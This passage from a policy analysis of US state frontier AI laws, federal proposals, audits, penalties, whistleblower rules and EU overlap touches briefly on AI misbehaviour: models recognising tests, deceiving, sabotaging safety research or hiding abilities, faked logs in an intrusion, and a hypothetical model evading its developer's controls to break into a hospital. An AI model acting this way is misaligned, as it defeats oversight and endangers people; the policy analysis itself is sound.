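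A statute might therefore add less delay than it seems to, and it could give companies published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, which they lack now. It would also remove their option of refusing the request, though few companies would want to risk refusing. For developers whom the administration hasn't been asking to wait, a license would be an entirely new burden, so coverage has to be much narrower than it is for a disclosure rule.

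### The case for binding standards

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the fullest argument for going beyond disclosure. ARI objects that SB 53 would let a developer write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it doesn't consider the risk important. A developer that had promised more could drop the commitment by publishing a new policy. And if a developer found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, SB 53 itself wouldn't require the developer to act on it.

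ARI is largely right about the text, and Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment shows that even a safety-minded company may use the freedom the text allows. ARI also noted that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quoted the governor's own working group, which concluded that independent verification was "necessary to validate industry claims".

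Defenders of disclosure can reply that a company that publicly admitted doing nothing would alarm its customers, staff and legislators. They can also reasonably argue for finding out which precautions work before requiring them. Their case was stronger in 2025 than it is now. California's law has been in force for most of a year, yet the public learned about the faked logs in the Hugging Face intrusion from METR, an outside investigator. This suggests that self-reporting won't supply all the evidence needed to write standards, though it doesn't establish which standards are right.

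The original RAISE Act, which ARI praised, has also become less useful as an example because New York replaced its binding safety provisions before they took effect. No American state has yet tried binding standards for frontier models, so neither side can cite results.

In September 2026 a coalition made the argument to the Senate in a letter published by ARI (2026). The signatories included 20 organizations, among them Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and to require independent audits, while leaving states free to do more. They also wanted examinations before both internal deployment and public release. They did not say what the standards should contain, as is normal in a short letter, though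 most of the difficulty is in deciding this.

### Too few auditors and immature tests

TechNet objected to the Illinois audits because national standards were lacking, but auditors may also be in short supply. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that OpenAI's blueprint relied on a market of private assessors that would have to be built from scratch. An audit rule can cause unintended delays if there are too few assessors. The European Union tightened its medical device rules in 2021, for example, and had to postpone deadlines in 2023, largely because too few approved bodies were available to certify products in time.

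Frontier AI has an advantage here because American auditors would have only a handful of large developers to examine, while Europe had to recertify many thousands of devices. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that, with so few laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private market. Supporters of audits can also argue that nobody will train as an AI auditor until somebody has to hire one. Illinois's start date gives auditors about 18 months from the law's signing to prepare. That seems long enough to learn to check whether a company kept its promises, but probably not to judge reliably whether a model is safe.

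Setting test standards is harder than hiring staff. A model may behave well in a test because it is safe, because the testers didn't find how to draw out a dangerous ability, or because it detected that it was being tested. An early standard can also steer developers towards whatever is easy to measure. For these reasons, a statute should probably name the risks that companies must control and leave the tests to an agency that can replace them quickly. The July FRONTIER Act would have given the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, a deadline better suited to listing what a framework must contain than to developing a scientific standard.

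Critics of audits also worry that auditors will check paperwork rather than actual safety. For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a respected German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The certifier looked mainly at procedures and records, and the company deceived it. An auditor who checks only that an AI company filed its risk assessments could make the same mistake. Auditors can reduce this risk by arriving unannounced and rerunning some of the company's tests, though both make an audit more intrusive.

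More intrusive oversight means more people know how to misuse a model or where its defenses are weak. The July FRONTIER Act would have given verification organizations access to unredacted materials at any time. Developers reasonably fear that spies will find an audit firm easier to penetrate than a frontier laboratory. But auditors rarely need to take anything away. Evaluators can run their tests on the developer's computers and read sensitive results on its premises. This protects secrets far better than sending files to an outside firm, and it makes resident evaluators easier to justify.

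The sponsors answered most of these objections by limiting audits to very few companies. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin said the bill focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spared start-ups. This limit addresses the cost objection well but does less about security, because those companies hold the models most worth stealing.

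### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

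Commerce could then block the model only by getting an order from a federal court. To get one, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He mainly objected that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standard and that the government would find it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least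 demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The criticism of the evaluators is convincing. A ban on payment contingent on results stops a developer from paying for a favorable report, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator the next year. The Gujarat auditors had been under similar pressure. A license that officials can revoke at least gives an auditor a reason to resist it.

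The powers to block a model in the July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft were more alike than the critics suggested. FRONTIER also required an imminent catastrophic risk, used similar figures for deaths and damage, and barred federal officials from restricting a model on those grounds by any other route. The important difference is that FRONTIER would have let the Secretary stop a model and defend the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would have required the department to win in court first. If a model was already helping someone attack a power grid, even a few days in court could allow great harm. The draft also listed fewer dangers, omitting chemical and nuclear weapons.

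Anthropic told reporters that the draft reflected proposals it had openly advocated since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the backlash, it admitted that the section on displacing state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Stanciuc did not report a similar promise to license the evaluators or to let Commerce act without a court.

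## Setting penalties and enforcement powers

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Trade associations call California's fine excessive. Illinois's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said at the signing ceremony for his state's bill that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Both complaints have some merit, because the same limit applies to a late document and to a broken safety commitment.

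### How large the fines are

SB 1047 based its fines on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the maximum at 10% of that cost for a first offense and 30% for a repeat. A developer that spent $100 million on training, the minimum for the bill to apply, would have risked fines of up to $10 million and then $30 million. New York's legislature wrote the same dollar amounts into the first version of the RAISE Act.

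| Law or bill | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for later violations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of training compute cost | 30% of training compute cost |
| RAISE Act as first passed | $10 million | $30 million |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, depending on knowledge and danger | $10 million in the gravest cases |
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | $1 million |
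| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million |

SB 1047's fines would have applied only if a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. SB 53 sets a lower maximum fine but applies it to more kinds of conduct, whether or not anyone is harmed. Because the fines cover different conduct, the drop from $10 million to $1 million overstates how much California softened its approach.

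A fine based on training cost grows with the model, so a $1 billion training run would have exposed its developer to a fine of up to $100 million. But the fine would be small for a company that built a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by distillation. The European Union's AI Act instead uses worldwide annual revenue. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of that revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the limit would be $600 million. Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford, and the €15 million alternative covers a laboratory that has plenty of investors' money but few sales.

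A court order can matter more than a fine, because a developer might be willing to pay $1 million to release an untested model but couldn't pay to avoid an order to wait. Gluck notes that New York's attorney general can seek an injunction as well as a penalty. The penalty sections of the California and Illinois laws provide only for fines, though other state laws may provide other remedies. SB 1047 would have expressly allowed injunctions and punitive damages.

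### What counts as a violation

Large developers can face SB 53's fine for four kinds of conduct, according to the text in AGORA:

- failing to publish or send a required document that meets the law's requirements
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with their own framework

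The Illinois General Assembly added a fifth violation, failing to have the yearly audit done, but set no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have fined auditors up to $10,000.

Neither California's law nor Illinois's defines what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The developer skips the test for one model, then publishes a transparency report that claims it followed the framework but includes no results for that test. The attorney general could allege three violations: failing to follow the framework, making a false statement and publishing an incomplete document. California's maximum penalty would then be $3 million. Illinois's could be $7 million if the second and third violations count as "subsequent" to the first, or $3 million if that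 word refers only to conduct after an earlier penalty. If the developer did the same with four models, California's maximum would be $12 million.

Illinois's penalty for the main violations probably doesn't accumulate daily. Legislators set a separate fine of $1,000 "for each day" that a large developer fails to file a registration statement, but they didn't specify a daily fine for the main violations.

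The way a law counts violations can greatly change the total penalty. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that White Castle, a restaurant chain, broke the state's biometric privacy law every time it scanned an employee's fingerprint without proper consent. The company estimated its possible damages at more than $17 billion. Legislators changed the law the following year to allow one recovery per person. A court would surely hesitate to treat every reader of a false safety report as a separate $1 million violation, but drafters can settle the question in one sentence by specifying that violations are counted per document, per model or per incident.

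### Whether the fines deter

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money compares the cost of complying (C) with what it expects to lose by breaking the law. The expected loss is the probability of being caught (p) times the sum of the fine (F) and the damage to its reputation (L). The company complies if

C < p × (F + L).

A developer might have to spend $50,000 to investigate and write a required incident report. If it has only a 10% chance of being caught for not filing, a $1 million fine still gives it an expected loss of $100,000, so it would file even if it had no reputation to protect.

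Suppose the developer's framework requires another two weeks of testing, and the delay would cost $20 million in lost sales. Even if the company is certain to be caught, the $1 million fine is a twentieth of what it gains by releasing early. With a 50% chance of being caught, it would finish the tests only if it expected getting caught to do more than $39 million in damage to its reputation. A $10 million fine, the SB 1047 maximum for a $100 million training run, would lower that figure only to $30 million. The $100 million maximum for a $1 billion run would make the company wait even if it expected no damage to its reputation.

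These costs are invented, but the penalties can also be compared with real revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes and the equivalent of Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeat violation every 23 minutes. A developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold would take about 17 hours to bring in $1 million, so it would notice a penalty of that size but could easily survive it.

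The state laws therefore rely mostly on the threat of reputational damage to enforce their expensive duties. A public lawsuit accusing a company of lying about catastrophic risk could alarm customers, investors and staff, whatever the fine. The damage would be greatest for a company that sells itself as safe and much smaller for one whose customers don't expect it to be careful, though the second kind presumably needs deterring most.

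A legislator can also raise the probability that violators are caught, which increases both the expected fine and the expected reputational loss. Illinois's audits will probably do this, because a developer must send the state a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, including the requirement to comply with the framework. The attorney general then starts with a list of possible violations instead of having to find them.

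### Paperwork errors and the right to cure

In their joint letter on SB 53, the trade associations objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to cure a violation and for enforcement only against material failures.

SB 53 sets no minimum fine and bases the amount on the severity of the violation, though the letter describes the fine as if it were fixed. A court could therefore impose a few hundred dollars for a late document, and the attorney general doesn't have to sue over every mistake.

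The exception for good-faith statements, however, doesn't cover a developer that publishes an incomplete report because it honestly misunderstands its duties, or one that overlooks a step in its own framework. Such a developer has to trust the attorney general and the court to be sensible.

SB 53 once dealt with this problem better. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed three levels of penalty. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have cost up to $10,000, though a developer could have avoided the penalty for its first one by correcting it within 30 days of notice. A knowing violation that endangered nobody, or an unknowing one that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, would have cost up to $100,000. A knowing violation that created such a risk would have cost up to $1 million the first time and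 up to $10 million after that.

By September legislators had replaced the July version's penalty levels with a single $1 million limit. This removed both the chance for careful companies to fix an innocent mistake and the $10 million fine for reckless ones. A drafter who wants to satisfy both sides should start from the July version, raise its top penalty to a share of revenue, and leave the rest mostly unchanged.

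A 60-day right to cure every violation would be a mistake. A company can correct a missing document by publishing it, but it can't go back and run a test that was due before a model's release. The effect on incident reporting would be worse, because a developer could ignore the deadline, wait for the attorney general to discover the incident and send a notice, and then file within 60 days without penalty. The July version did not protect deliberate delay in this way because it allowed developers to cure only unknowing violations.

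The request to punish only material failures is stronger, particularly for breaches of a framework. A detailed framework may contain hundreds of commitments, and a company that misses one internal meeting it promised to hold has technically failed to comply. A competitor with a vaguer framework has fewer ways to break the law. Limiting fines to material breaches would reduce this disadvantage of writing a detailed framework. Illinois already has auditors assess whether a developer has "substantially complied", but its penalty section doesn't limit fines in this way.

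### Liability for a company's own promises

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned the wording of a framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which chief executive Sam Altman described as the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

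OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. It concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

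The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

If the case went to court, good faith might protect OpenAI from liability for publicly stating that it had complied, but it would not excuse a breach of the framework itself. The court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant. Courts usually read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. Legislators could adopt the same rule for safety frameworks, which would at least stop a company from benefiting from its own poor drafting.

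Companies might respond to penalties by promising less. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking a commitment but not for openly dropping it, so a cautious lawyer will prefer vague promises to firm ones. It is hard to show that the law has caused this, because competition could explain the weakened commitments that Zhu found just as well as liability does.

The incentive to promise less is fairly weak while the fine is $1 million. It would be much stronger if a company risked $100 million for breaking a promise and nothing for not making it. A drafter who wants fines on the scale of SB 1047's therefore needs minimum standards that apply regardless of what a company's framework says. A drafter who prefers to let companies write their own frameworks can still impose heavy fines for lying and for concealing incidents, since a developer can't avoid those duties by promising less. Tyler Johnston,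 who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

### Who enforces the laws

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot penalize anyone. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). SB 53 charges developers no fee, so the state has to pay for this work.

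New York gives the administrative work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which Cooley describes as an active regulator with experience of cyber incident reports. The department's own power to fine is narrow, although Davis Wright Tremaine credits the department with broad enforcement authority. It can fine a large developer $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees, for failing to register, filing false information or not paying its share of the office's costs. The attorney general has to bring the cases that carry larger penalties.

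Illinois divides responsibility in much the same way. Its emergency management agency runs the registration system and can impose the $1,000 daily fine after a hearing, while only the attorney general can sue over the main violations. Anthropic earns $1,000 in about half a second, so the daily fine is better suited to getting a company to file a form than to keeping an unregistered one out of the state.

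The fees should give the administrative offices in New York and Illinois steadier budgets than California's. New York can charge large developers for direct and indirect costs, and Illinois can also recover any shortfall from earlier years. If an office of ten people cost $2.4 million a year and eight developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $300,000. Over four years, even a developer that obeyed the law would pay $1.2 million, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

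These fees apparently don't cover the expensive part of enforcement, which is going to court. A case about whether a company tested a model properly would need technical experts, access to internal records and lawyers able to face the country's best firms. It could easily cost the state more than $1 million. Illinois deposits its fines in a fund connected with the attorney general's office, but a single fine might not cover the cost of the case that produced it. A low limit on fines therefore weakens deterrence both by reducing what a violator pays and by giving the state less reason to pursue a difficult violation.

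The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right of action, so a member of the public can't sue a developer simply for violating them. California's SB 53 has no such provision. It reserves only the civil penalty for the attorney general, so someone who lost money might be able to sue under the state's unfair competition law, though a court could reject the suit.

Allowing private suits would probably add little before a disaster, because a missing risk summary or a skipped test rarely injures an identifiable person. It would also invite disputes over how to count violations, like the one White Castle faced. A person injured by a model can still try an ordinary negligence claim, because the California and Illinois laws preserve existing remedies. The federal SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

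### Whistleblowers

Violations inside a company often come to light only if an employee reports them. SB 53 protects safety staff, whom it calls "covered employees", from retaliation at every frontier developer, large or small. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem, but not reports to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53.

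SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. When deciding whether to issue it, the judge must consider whether refusing would deter other employees from speaking up.

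Under SB 53, whistleblowers can obtain only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The law preserves remedies under other laws, so an employee who reported something illegal could probably also seek damages under California's general whistleblower law. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law probably couldn't, although legislators created the new protection largely for such employees.

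The trade associations considered existing whistleblower law sufficient and objected that a special standard "for just one industry" would cause confusion. They cited a state law on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as examples of existing protection. Neither is a good substitute, because the state law concerns hazards to workers and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies.

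The general law, however, protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, and SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own framework. A sales engineer who reports to the government that the company skipped a promised test therefore has some protection, even though she isn't a covered employee. But someone outside the safety staff who warns about a danger that the framework never addressed remains unprotected.

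Contractors have less protection. The July 2025 version of SB 53 protected freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members, and barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess catastrophic risk. Legislators removed these protections in September. A contract tester who finds that a model can help someone make a nerve agent may therefore have to choose between honoring a confidentiality agreement and warning the state.

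The three states differ more on whistleblower protection than their AI laws suggest. Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the whistleblower and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents these Illinois requirements as going beyond California's. The difference is in Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which already protects any employee who tells a government agency in good faith about a substantial and specific danger to the public, whether or not the danger is illegal. SB 315 added protection for any employee who discloses a violation of the new AI law and did not limit who may receive the disclosure, so its literal wording would cover a tip to a newspaper.

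New York removed the RAISE Act's whistleblower section, which had protected contractors and carried a $10,000 fine per violation. The loss is smaller than it looks because New York's general labor law also covers independent contractors and reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The trade associations' argument would therefore have been stronger in Illinois or New York than it was in California. A contractor may well be safer in New York than in California, even though California's AI law has a chapter on whistleblowers and New York's doesn't mention them.

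Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer impose confidentiality requirements on its auditors and gives them no express right to warn the state about a danger before the audit report is finished. A drafter who requires audits should add that right, since the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the evidence.

None of the three laws rewards whistleblowers. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is small compared with the pay and stock a senior AI researcher might lose by speaking up. Copying the SEC's reward would therefore achieve little without larger fines.

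### Enforcement since January 2026

No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI is the only known public complaint that a company broke the law. Nolan reported that Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Bonta has pursued AI companies over other conduct. In January his office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexually explicit images that its chatbot Grok had made of adults and possibly minors without their consent. Reuters reported in February that the investigation was continuing. The images fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Bonta has also announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion.

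New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Starting on the same date, California's attorney general must publish anonymized yearly figures on whistleblower reports. The first figures should show whether any covered employees have contacted his office about a frontier developer, but not which company they worked for.

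## Handling overlapping state, federal and European duties

From January 2027, a large frontier developer that sells its models throughout the United States and Europe will have to follow at least four sets of safety rules. Many companies, investors and federal officials call the American part of this a patchwork and want Congress to replace it. Their argument has four steps:

1. States will write different laws.
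2. Complying with the differences will be expensive.
3. The expense will exceed what each state's residents gain.
4. Congress should therefore set one rule for the whole country.

People usually make the patchwork argument about state AI laws in general. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that state legislators proposed more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed nearly 150. But most of those laws cover things like hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes, so they could form a serious patchwork even if the frontier laws do not.

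### How similar the frontier laws are

CSIS compared six state frontier bills with the European Union's Code of Practice, the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit and a framework proposed by Anthropic. All nine require or promise that companies will write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and mitigate risks. The state bills also grew more alike as they moved through their legislatures. After California enacted SB 53, New York and Massachusetts legislators rewrote their bills to resemble it. CSIS calls this a possible "lock-in effect".

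CSIS says the texts are similar because the same people worked on many of them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and was vice-chair of a working group on the European code. The 10^26 threshold came from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023.

Lawyers describe the three enacted laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the laws "an emerging patchwork". The law firm Wiley, in its alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls New York's version "another unique state standard", mainly because of its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The laws do still differ, but a company can list the differences on one page.

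| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Risk summaries in machine-readable form | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the AI law | Yes | No | Yes |
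| Maximum fine for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

CSIS gives Illinois's ordinary incident deadline as 15 days, but the enacted text published by the Illinois General Assembly sets it at 72 hours.

None of these differences forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. A developer could write its framework in the detail New York requires, publish its risk summaries in a machine-readable format, report incidents within 72 hours and hire an auditor. It would then meet the strictest version of most duties and could use the same documents in every state. New York and Illinois also request nearly the same information on their registration forms, including the names of everyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer.

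The claim that states will legislate differently therefore describes the existing frontier laws poorly, but it may become more accurate. Michigan's pending bill would cover developers that have spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million on models over the previous year, so it could apply to different companies. New York's regulator can add requirements by rule. California could create the largest difference, because AB 1 would lower both the compute threshold and the number of injuries that make a risk catastrophic. Illinois has at least prevented differences within the state by barring its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

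### What Europe requires

Europe's AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. CSIS explains that developers of general-purpose models above roughly 10^23 FLOP must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model is above 10^25 FLOP, or the European AI Office designates it as posing systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and three above 10^26, which is California's compute threshold. On those public estimates, Europe's heavier duties covered about six times as many models as California's threshold did.

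The Act states these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, and send both to the AI Office. They have to publish summaries only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. The state laws require companies to publish much more of this material. The Code requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone suitable. The Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American frontier laws leave out.

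Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must therefore show the AI Office by some other means that it complies with the Act.

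The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order companies to reduce risks and impose the revenue-based fines described earlier. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the European Union's "Digital Omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, did not change the enforcement date.

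The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. Many of them will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the National Law Review reports that AI built into products such as medical devices and toys has until August 2028. Frontier developers gained no extra time for their main duties, but they may have gained a simpler relationship with regulators. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This partly addresses Europe's own patchwork problem, in which 27 countries enforce one law.

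### One incident, four reports

Suppose the $2 billion laboratory from the earlier comparison sells its model in Europe and has signed the Code. A customer uses the model to manage software. The model evades the laboratory's controls and breaks into the computers of a Belgian hospital. The hospital restores its systems within hours, but the delay to an operation injures a patient. The laboratory learns all of this at noon on Monday 1 March 2027.

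In all three states, this incident counts as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. Their laws don't require the injury to happen inside the state. In Europe, it counts as both a serious cybersecurity breach, which CSIS lists with a five-day deadline, and harm to a person's health, which has a 15-day deadline.

| | Recipient | Due | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved |
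| New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Noon on 4 March | Same as California |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Noon on 4 March | Same as California |
| European Union | AI Office | 6 March | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model's role, the company's response, suspected cause |

If patients were still in danger, the state laws would also require the laboratory to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours, and one warning could satisfy all three. If the attack had done serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, the European report would be due in two days, before any of the ordinary state reports.

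Most of the work is finding out what happened, and the laboratory has to do that only once. In an invented but plausible example, engineers might spend 200 hours investigating, and lawyers might spend 20 writing the short description and explaining why the incident qualifies. Filing might take two hours for each recipient. Reporting to California alone would take 222 hours, and reporting to all four recipients in the three states would take 228, less than 3% more. The European report might add 32 hours, 30 of them to answer its additional questions.

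Those figures exclude the work that follows the initial reports. Officials in several places may ask different questions, and lawyers will want every answer to be consistent because a plaintiff could use any contradiction. The European code also requires a company to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and then a final report. Responding to four separate investigations would be much more burdensome than filing four forms, which is a reason for regulators to share what they learn even if their laws differ.

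The European and state duties often don't overlap. If criminals stole a company's model weights and nobody was injured, the Code would require a report within five days, but the states would require none. Counting the European report as duplication would therefore exaggerate the burden of overlapping rules.

### Costs, local benefits and the Commerce Clause

A state law on catastrophic risks is hard to judge by its benefit to that state's residents alone. If California's rules helped to prevent an engineered pandemic, people in Ohio would benefit too. Ohioans can also read the frameworks that California makes companies publish. The first state to pass a disclosure law may therefore do far more good than its local benefits would suggest.

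By the same reasoning, later copies of a state law are less valuable. A tenth state that adopted California's text would add another enforcer and another store of confidential information, but its residents would learn almost nothing new from the published documents. Illinois's audits are easier to defend because they produce evidence that California's law doesn't. The patchwork argument is therefore weaker against a state that adds a useful check than against one that duplicates another state's filing requirements.

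Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional even if Congress never acts. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not unduly burden it, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. States also face limits on controlling business that takes place entirely outside their borders.

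Perault and Ramaswamy applied this to the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it. A developer in Seattle might train a model there and have no customers in New York, yet fall under the law because another company used the model in New York. The developer would have to publish information about decisions made and carried out in Washington State. They thought the costs would fall hardest on start-ups, which can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the expense on to customers. They also suggested that the laws could make AI less safe if small teams had to study catastrophes instead of fixing everyday problems.

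The best reply comes from a case that Perault and Ramaswamy discuss themselves, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, although farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. Perault and Ramaswamy report an estimated cost of $290 million to $348 million. The Supreme Court still upheld the law. Farmers could change all their operations, separate the pork meant for California or stop selling there, and compliance costs alone did not make the burden unconstitutional. The justices also rejected a rule that would automatically strike down state laws with effects outside the state.

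A frontier developer has similar choices, and California's interest in preventing mass deaths is at least as strong as its interest in how farmers house pigs. The complaint about start-ups also fits the current laws poorly, because New York removed the original safety standards after the essay appeared, and the heavier duties now apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A challenge to the current frontier laws would probably fail.

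A dormant Commerce Clause challenge would still have some chance. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and four of those six sided with the pork producers. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law because it controlled the price of insulin sales outside the state, though a price rule is quite different from a disclosure rule. The developer of an open-weight model has the best case, since it can't stop people in New York from downloading a copy and so can't leave the market. Developers could also challenge mandatory disclosure under the First Amendment.

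Dunne expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many did with Europe's privacy law. That keeps compliance simple, but it means that legislators in Sacramento and Springfield effectively write rules for people in Texas who can't vote for them. Supporters of national legislation have a fair political objection to this, even if a court challenge would fail and the extra paperwork is trivial.

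### Meeting state duties through a federal standard

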